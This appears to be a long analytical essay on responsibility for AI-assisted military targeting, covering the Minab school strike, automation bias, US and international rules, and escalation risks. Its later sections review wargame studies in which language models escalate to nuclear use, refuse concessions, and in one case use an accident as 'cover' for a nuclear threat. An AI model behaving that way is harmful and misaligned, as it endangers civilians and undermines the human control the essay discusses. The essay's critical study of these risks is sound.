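The reply seems right for software like the classifier at the bridge. It works less well for errors that nobody could have foreseen after honest testing. Ordinary weapons can also fail unforeseeably, as when a shell has a hidden crack, and people call the result an accident. Sparrow could object that a machine's decision to kill is not like a crack in a shell. That objection is serious for the aircraft he imagines, but a wrong label and a quick approval caused the deaths on the bus, and people were responsible for how the army used both.

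The responsibility gap also has a less philosophical version. Drinkall, who credits the term to Andreas Matthias (2004), describes the worry that when people work with AI, agency is spread so widely that it obscures who is responsible. In this version, one or more people are to blame for the bus, but outsiders cannot work out who.

### Blaming the nearest person

Outsiders who can't work out who is to blame for a failure may blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly take the blame for a failure, although the operator had little control over it, and so protect the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which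 crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose speed readings had failed.

The operator at the bridge is in much the same position. Her name is on the approval, but the people who set the length of her queue, or decided that 92 per cent was good enough to show her, probably aren't named in any record.

Sparrow worried that nobody would take the blame, and Elish worries that the wrong person will. Both can happen in one case if an army punishes the operator and investigates no further. But Elish's point doesn't excuse every operator. If the video showed children getting on the bus and the operator approved the strike anyway, she had enough control to deserve blame.

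### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

Governments usually answer these worries by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Whether that person has any real control depends partly on how much time they have to review each one.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day. If one person spends 20 seconds on each, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each name that Lavender produced, they can review them all in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the review takes about 167 hours, which would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts to finish in a day.

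The number of targets is realistic. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, with help from the Maven Smart System.

The extra time may be worth a great deal. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that a reviewer catches a quarter of the errors in 20 seconds and three quarters in ten minutes. At these rates, which are guesses, fifteen wrongful strikes would get through the quick review and five would get through the slow one. The slow review would take about 161 more hours of work, or about 16 hours for each of the ten additional wrongful strikes it prevents. An armed force that can hit 1,000 targets in a day can probably find 21 reviewers. It can also spread the work over months if it knows the targets in advance, as it does with fixed buildings.

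More time helps only if the reviewer has something new to look at. If the screen shows the same picture and database entry that the software used, she can study them for ten minutes and still reach the same wrong conclusion. To check the software's judgment, she needs a second source, such as a recent satellite image, and the authority to say no without having to explain why the day's total is down.

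### Deference to machine advice

People also tend to go along with a machine even when they have the time and the information to disagree. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss something because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students in a simple flight simulator for *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and the rest had only the instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although they could see instruments that contradicted it and had been told that those instruments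 were always reliable.

Students have less at stake than officers, but professionals also defer to software. In *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26 per cent more likely.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little deferred to it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make operators more likely to defer too much, though the participants in this study weren't soldiers.

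It is sensible for a human reviewer to defer to a machine that is better at the task, but the reviewer's approval then adds little safety. Reviewers help only if they catch more wrong proposals than they would by chance, without rejecting too many good ones. A record of rejections is weak evidence of this by itself. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who rejects ten at random will catch an average of only 0.2 errors.

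Machines have sometimes been less accurate than people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since, but an analyst who deferred to that version in bad weather would have been much less accurate than if she had relied on her own judgment.

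### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10:45 a.m. (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Other counts are higher, reaching about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

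The school stood next to a naval base that American forces attacked that day. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base and found from satellite images and other videos that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting, *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that American officials have also acknowledged that Maven helped to identify the campaign's most important targets and to choose weapons for them.

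The explanation for the strike comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Bloomberg reported that military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected. These reports are consistent with one another, and the Pentagon could confirm or correct them by publishing its findings.

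Software's role is much less certain. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and O'Connor mentions reports that blame an over-reliance on AI. But these reports don't establish that Claude or any other program proposed the school as a target, or that any program assessed the building instead of just passing on the old label. Officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. When reporters asked in March whether AI had a role, Central Command declined to comment.

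The software at the bridge misread a picture. At Minab, if the reports about the database are right, a person had classified the building, perhaps correctly at the time, and it later became a school. Software could have made this worse by turning old entries into targets faster than anyone could check them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up that kind of error if it just copies what the military already does.

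The legal question is whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. Some facts are still missing, but checking seems to have been feasible, because the building was fixed in place, the United States chose the date of the attack, and an analyst had reportedly spotted the change seven years earlier. Under Additional Protocol I, a school is presumed not to be in military use in case of doubt. A planner who saw only the old entry would have had no doubt, and the duty to verify is meant for that situation.

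The last person to approve the strike is a poor candidate for most of the blame. Whoever should have refreshed the target file, and whoever left the analyst's system unconnected to the planners' system, probably had more control over the outcome.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World reports that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. This is a good use of software, because comparing thousands of old entries with recent images and school websites is tedious for people. But Maven still can't correct the official databases, so a person has to act on its warnings.

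Finding out who was responsible has gone badly. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. The television station KEYT reports that a general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version of the report in April, which Central Command has held since. In May the head of the command said the investigation was "coming to an end", but by late November the Pentagon still hadn't released the report. An outside investigator is of limited use if the command under investigation can withhold the report.

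In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to avoid civilian casualties, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after a strike like the one at Minab. Such a pause has a precedent in civil aviation, where airlines and regulators routinely ground a type of aircraft after a suspicious crash, though an air force would find it harder to stop in the middle of a war.

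The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on the subject on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control when AI shortens the time they have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, where people know how long reviewers actually spend on a target.

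One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets. He also warned that a single design flaw can have outsized effects when software combines so much of the intelligence. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) suggested in *Questions for Congress* what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. The most useful answers would probably be how many proposals each reviewer handles in a shift and how many she rejects.

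### The rules in December 2026

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some defensive systems, such as those that protect a crewed ship from missile attack, and allows waivers in urgent cases.

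The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If the operator at the bridge clicks on the box around the bus, she has selected the target, so the weapon isn't autonomous. If she sends a drone to destroy any troop carrier it finds on the road, the drone selects the target and is autonomous, even if it runs the same classifier and makes the same mistake. The army would have to put the drone, but not the screen, through a senior review, though a person who clicks every 20 seconds may contribute little more to the decision than the one who launched the drone.

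Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. That sounds sensible, but an update that covers only weapons would still leave out software like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve.

The other disputed phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define it in its draft of the annual defence bill. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Commanders and operators would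 have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a central record of failures and near misses, and bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The record of near misses may be the most valuable of these. A commander answers for errors she could have foreseen, and if the record lists four earlier incidents involving buses, she can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen another. But the committee's text is a draft, and it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test whether systems work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

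"Ultimate human responsibility" could also worsen the problem Elish describes, in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over. If the law names commanders and operators as responsible but operators get no more than 20 seconds to review each judgment, it will help investigators assign blame without giving operators more time to prevent errors.

The Pentagon is reorganising to field autonomous systems faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs a new law, but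 according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one.

A single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes might improve accountability, because one officer would answer for what the forces receive. But the mission in the memo is about speed, scale and cost, and other commands would presumably still decide whom to attack. Unless someone writes down which headquarters answers for the classifier, the new command could become one more party for the others to blame.

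No binding international rules deal specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and a Peruvian diplomat proposed negotiating a treaty text by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

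The convention's review conference didn't agree to that. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers the weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

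Russia is right that the duty to verify a target applies whatever tools an army uses. But existing law doesn't specify how much checking is enough when software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and a treaty could. The treaty would also have to cover the right systems. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States could ban all of these weapons, and the operator at the bridge would still have the same queue and the same 20 seconds.

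### What a record must contain

The legal tests are of little use if nobody can find out what happened. The *Vincennes* investigators could compare the crew's memories with the ship's data because Aegis had recorded it. A system that proposes targets should keep at least the following records for every proposal.

| What the system records | What an investigator could learn about the bus |
|---|---|
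| The inputs, including images, database entries and the date of each | Whether the picture was good enough, and whether anyone already knew that a bus used the bridge at that hour |
| The software version and its settings | Whether this version had passed a review, and whether it repeats the mistake on the same picture |
| The label and confidence, exactly as the operator saw them | Whether she had any reason to doubt it |
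| When the proposal appeared, when she opened it and when she approved it | Whether she had time to check, and whether she used it |
| The name of the approver, and of whoever set the confidence threshold and the pace of work | Who had control over the decision |

The system has to save its original output, because a language model may give a different answer when rerun later, even with the same inputs and software. It also helps to log which images an operator looked at, because the recorded times can mislead if she leaves a proposal open while she answers the telephone. Recording when each database entry was last checked would also have been useful at Minab, where a warning that nobody had checked an entry for years might have made someone look again.

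The record should cover rejected proposals as well as approved ones. Otherwise nobody can calculate the rejection rate, and a command could mislead outsiders by showing them only the approvals that look careful.

Armed forces will object that such records are secret, but secrecy justifies only limiting who reads them. They will also object that officers who expect an investigation will hesitate when they ought to act. This is a fair concern for a crew with a missile 90 seconds away, but the system can keep the log automatically, and investigators can take the 90 seconds into account. When the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, a little hesitation is reasonable.

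Someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances, should hold a copy of the record. A command could then still dispute its contents but couldn't withhold it for eight months.

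## How automated judgments can escalate a conflict

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Automated judgments can cause it even when every system works as designed. An investigation can establish who was responsible for a wrong judgment, but the other side may retaliate first. The strike on the bus at the bridge killed thirty passengers. If they were Red citizens and Red's government believes the strike is the start of an invasion, many more people may die before any inquiry opens.

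### Four ways to a wider war

Suppose, as in the planner's game, that the river is Red's border and Red has nuclear weapons. At 5:00 one morning a Red drone strays across the water, and four seconds later Blue's air defences shoot it down. Red's radar traces the interceptor back to its launcher. Red's guns are already authorised to return fire, and within a minute they destroy the launcher and kill six soldiers. Blue's radar traces the shells back to the guns, and by 5:03 Blue's rockets are landing ten kilometres inside Red. Blue's defence minister gets the first telephone call at 5:09. Each reply followed a rule that somebody had approved, but nobody had approved an attack on Red's territory over a stray drone.

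*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players managed a future crisis in East Asia with heavily automated forces, and human controllers decided the outcomes. The players changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to signal resolve. Some weapons then reacted with force to situations the players hadn't anticipated, and the conflict escalated without anyone choosing it. A single game can't show how likely this is, but the signalling is still worrying because it gives a government that wants to look determined a reason to reduce human control over its weapons.

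An accident can start the same exchange. A Red soldier drops a shell in an ammunition store while a Blue drone happens to be overhead. Red's warning software was trained on hundreds of air strikes, most of which involved a drone and then an explosion, so it labels the event a strike. Red shells the nearest Blue battery. Blue knows that it didn't attack anyone, so it concludes that Red has started a war. Each government now has what looks like good evidence that the other attacked first.

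Two automated systems can also escalate against each other without any accident. Suppose that Blue's program keeps 20 per cent more drones over the river than Red has, and Red's program keeps 10 per cent more than Blue has. Each full round of replies multiplies Red's drones by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32. If Red starts with 10, it has about 160 after ten rounds. If Blue's program instead kept only 80 per cent as many drones as Red, the multiplier would be 0.88 and Red would be down to about three. The numbers grow whenever the product of the two programs' multipliers is above 1, and neither designer can check this without knowing the other's program. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed each other's prices up in this way on Amazon. One always charged about 1.27 times the other's price, while the other charged very slightly less than its rival, and the price of a biology book about flies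 rose to more than $23 million.

The remaining danger is that an adjudicator's rulings in a wargame can lead staff to plan for escalation in a real conflict. Suppose Blue fires warning shots at a Red patrol, and the adjudicator rules that the patrol withdraws. Blue then shells a ford that Red holds, and the adjudicator rules that Red gives it up. In another run, Blue offers talks, and the adjudicator rules that Red uses the time to bring up its reserve. The staff conclude that force works and talking doesn't, and next year's real plan opens with shelling. Matlin, who wants safety cases for games like this, calls the problem "escalation-through-adjudication". Matlin and colleagues had earlier warned that a creative AI adjudicator's latitude allows for "inappropriate scenario escalation", and that the risk grows when AI also plays the sides, since fewer people are watching.

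Before the game, an organiser can test the adjudicator for a bias towards force by submitting a forceful plan and a restrained one for the same crisis, several times each, from both sides. If the restrained plan never gets the better result, she should find out whether the scenario justifies that or the adjudicator is biased.

### When a warning is probably false

When attacks are rare, most of a warning system's alarms can be false even if the system is very good. Suppose a system examines a million events, of which 100 are real attacks and 999,900 are harmless. It catches 99 per cent of the attacks, or 99 of them, and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless events, or about 1,000. About 9 per cent of the flagged events are therefore real attacks. An officer who knows only that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks would probably guess a much higher figure.

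A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons. With the same error rates, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and only one of the 1,000 false alarms, so an event that both sensors flag is real about 99 per cent of the time. If the same thing fools both sensors, the second flag adds no information.

The chance that a warning is real also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. If one alert in 100 were real, a flagged event would be real 91 per cent of the time. Officers therefore have some reason to take a warning more seriously during a crisis. But nobody knows the true rate, frightened people tend to guess high, and a wrong guess does the most harm during a crisis.

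On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before. Shortly after midnight the computer reported that an American missile was on its way, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

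His reasoning about the five missiles fits the calculation above. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred would begin so small, while false alarms are usually this small. The chance that the warning is real then falls from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. A program could have made the same adjustment only if its designers had thought of it beforehand.

The Petrov case, often cited as proof that a human must stay in control, supports having someone who can doubt the machine, check other evidence and draw on knowledge that isn't in the program. It is weaker support for simply requiring human approval. Petrov said it was lucky he had been on duty, since his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. He also had no power to launch anything. His job was to report, and a report of an attack would have left Soviet leaders a few minutes to decide.

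Governments have since committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but not always over the warnings that inform the decision. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which covers a warning like the one Petrov received. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement mentions only the decision, so a president could keep full control of it and still base it on an automated warning that nobody had time to question. Russia joined neither the 2022 commitments nor the 2024 statement.

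The US defence authorisation act for 2025 also made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, and the Senate committee's draft from June 2026 would bar AI from the decision to launch. In *Play to Prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach expects the final say to stay mostly with humans because large nuclear states fear losing control. Rautenbach thinks it equally important to find out where AI could influence the people who have that say.

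### Language models as national leaders

Several groups of researchers have had language models play the leaders in a simulated crisis. Because the models were players, the results don't show how they would adjudicate. But each experiment also needed some way to decide what the players' moves achieved, and in at least one, that method probably affected the result a great deal.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* describes an early experiment that is now mostly of historical interest, since its models date from 2023. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peaceful steps such as trade agreements to nuclear attack. To resolve these moves, the simulation changed numbers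 such as a country's military capacity by a fixed amount for each action and had a separate model, GPT-3.5, summarize the consequences.

All five models the researchers tested escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even in a scenario that began without conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds in a policy brief that the most escalatory and least predictable model was the only one that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers.

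That experiment had no human players to compare the models with. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) play the same game. The players advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Their choices were not adjudicated. Whatever they recommended in the first of the two moves, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired in the second and killed or injured Chinese militia members.

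Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. The models were not more aggressive in every respect. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically.

The simulated teams were poor imitations of human ones in other ways. Their discussions kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, then the ships, then to avoid escalation. Oddly, adding these to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often. Perhaps it gave the first priority more weight than a cautious adviser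 would.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The most alarming results come from a later experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

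At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and strategic nuclear threats appeared in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents backed down to a lower level after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

A fixed formula resolved the moves and rewarded escalation. Each action had a value hidden from the models, such as −95 for surrender, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The side that chose the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, even though fighting at a higher level destroyed more of both sides' forces. A large enough lead won the game. A leader who made a concession would lose ground unless the opponent conceded at least as much.

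The rule for threats strengthened this effect. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities had a value of 850, but it counted as only 350 until someone used a nuclear weapon. Against an opponent waging all-out conventional war, the gap was 250 before the first nuclear strike and 750 after it. Payne designed the rule to preserve the distinction between conventional and nuclear war, but it also tripled the reward for such a threat after the first strike. The models received the change in territory after every turn but not the values, so they could still learn which actions gained territory.

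This weakens some of the paper's conclusions. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in the games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. Payne takes this as support for the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who argued that the side more willing to escalate gains the advantage. But the formula made that side win, so its victories are not evidence that it would win in a real crisis.

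The scenarios also pushed the models towards force, so some escalation was to be expected. In one, both leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another included a warning that allies would defect from a leader who appeared weak.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. Its typical peak rose from 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between threatening cities and a final warning. It won 75 per cent of the games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of the time limit itself is hard to isolate. The result still matters to anyone who tests a model before relying on its advice, because a model that looks restrained when it has plenty of time may behave quite differently when it is about to lose.

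The simulation also imposed accidents. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or any higher action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised a lower choice, from 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that rewarded striking first.

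A model could have used its public statement to tell its opponent about an accident, but some treated the accident as an opportunity. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a nuclear threat it already favored. A real government might make the same calculation, and its opponent would have no way to tell whether it had acted by accident or on purpose.

### The dispute over the cause

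League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected AI players to escalate but did not see this at first. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes three versions of a wargame crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first, the AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one country, Red, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players found a way out of the crisis without a nuclear demonstration. In the third, Red was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

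League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game matter more than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't settle the question. Unlike Payne's game, theirs let the players set their own goals and had no list of moves. The article also doesn't specify what adjudicated the moves, which could matter because an adjudicator that let peace offers succeed would have kept the first two versions calm.

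Others blame the text that models learn from. The Decoder quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both 2024 studies, as saying that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. Schneider's team thinks writers describe wars in more detail than crises that ended peacefully. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) adds that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private.

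This explanation is plausible, but The Decoder's example of a neglected peaceful ending, the Cuban Missile Crisis, is a poor one because Payne counts about 260,000 words in the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers alone. A bigger problem for the explanation is research by Emery (2021), cited in both 2024 studies, which found that heavily automated wargames had also led to more nuclear use long before language models existed. Those programs hadn't learnt from books, although the people who wrote their rules presumably had. Emery argues that automation had this effect because a computer doesn't feel the weight of such a decision.

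The model's disposition matters too. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2, with the same rules and briefing, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suggests that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, though a deadline could overcome this reluctance. Panda and Reddie describe the hypothesis as nearly the opposite, that RLHF makes models escalate. The 2024 finding that the model without RLHF training was the most escalatory fits Payne's version better.

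But a model's disposition can't fully explain its behaviour, since GPT-5.2 behaved so differently from one scenario to the next. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reran the game with 27 actions and found that two simple changes by the user greatly reduced escalation, though it tested only one small model, which hadn't been trained for safety. Designers can also build restraint into an AI player. In November 2025, a team at George Mason University ran a wargame about an Arctic crisis in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run Russia. According to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a weighted model of Russian priorities, including limits on escalation, guided the AI's behaviour. The choice of weights therefore partly determines whether such an opponent escalates.

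League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these explanations. It would use one scenario and one model version, kept fixed throughout. Some players would pick moves from a list and others would write them freely, and within each group some would receive a goal and others would set their own. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough to cover these four versions of the game. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 14 percentage points between two of them.

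If nuclear use rises whenever Red has an assigned goal, with or without a list, the goal is the likely cause. If it rises whenever the players choose from a list, they are probably getting the idea of using nuclear weapons from the list. If it stays high in all four versions, the cause is more likely to be in the model or the scenario. Researchers could then test the role of the training text by training one copy of the model further on writing about restraint and the end of wars, and comparing it with an otherwise identical copy. They should also run every version under two adjudicators, one that gives territory to the more aggressive side and one that doesn't. League and Dawson don't include this second comparison, but Payne's formula is a strong reason to add it.

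Panda and Reddie object more broadly that calling such experiments wargames is a category error. Wargames exist to study how people make decisions, and the discussion afterward, when players explain their thinking, is often the most useful part. A game between two language models produces data about language models but very little about how U.S. presidents would behave, and they are still the people who would decide on a nuclear war.

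League and Dawson agree that these games reveal more about models than about people, but argue that leaders will increasingly decide with advice from AI, so the behaviour of models is becoming part of how crises unfold. This seems right, but it calls for a different experiment, because a game between two models can't show whether a president would accept a model's advice to strike. Researchers would have to give some human teams an AI adviser, leave other teams without one, and compare their decisions. Until someone has done this on a reasonable scale, a figure such as 95 per cent is evidence about three models under one set of rules, and nobody should quote it as the risk that AI adds to a real crisis.

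### How automation can steady a crisis

Much of the danger comes from leaders having too little time, and automation can give them more. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If software can confirm or rule out an attack in two minutes instead of the ten a staff needs, a president has 28 minutes left rather than 20.

Automated checking can also catch the kind of error that nearly caused a disaster in November 1979. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off before officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A program that compared every warning with the raw sensor data would probably have found the contradiction within seconds.

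Reliable automatic defences can also help prevent escalation. A crew that trusts its ship to stop a missile at the last moment can let an unidentified aircraft come closer before deciding whether to shoot. The loss of a machine is also much easier to accept than the loss of human life. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But governments may also take more risks with drones for the same reason, which would create more incidents to react to.

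Some people have defended automation even for nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Its defenders say that it made the Soviet Union safer, because Soviet leaders who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Payne cites research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. But this lack of control also makes the threat hard to call off, so it is an advantage only as long as the system never makes a mistake.

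Rautenbach points out that decision aids could, in theory, correct biases in human judgment. Red's commanders might have learned from a program that most explosions in ammunition stores are accidents. But leaders may not use the extra minutes to think. The planning and targeting programs that armed forces have bought so far are marketed mostly as ways to act faster.

### Limits that armed forces can set

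A delay is the simplest way to keep a system from retaliating before the people in charge can react. Commanders can let a system intercept incoming missiles at once but make it wait before firing back. If Red's guns had needed to wait ten minutes before returning fire across the river, both governments would have heard about the drone while it was still the only loss. But a delay also gives a battery that is shelling troops ten more minutes to continue. A commander might therefore apply it only to targets across the border, or allow immediate fire once people are dying. Designers can also cap the response, for instance by never letting a system send more drones than the other side has sent, to keep two automated systems from escalating in response to each other.

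Some actions should wait for human approval however long it takes. Good candidates are firing across a border for the first time, attacking a crewed ship, and hitting anything the enemy uses to detect or control nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so commanders would have to write such a list themselves. They would also have to decide what the system does when nobody answers a request for approval. If a minister is asleep and the system fires after five minutes of silence, she has no control over the decision. The system should hold its fire by default but continue to defend itself while it waits.

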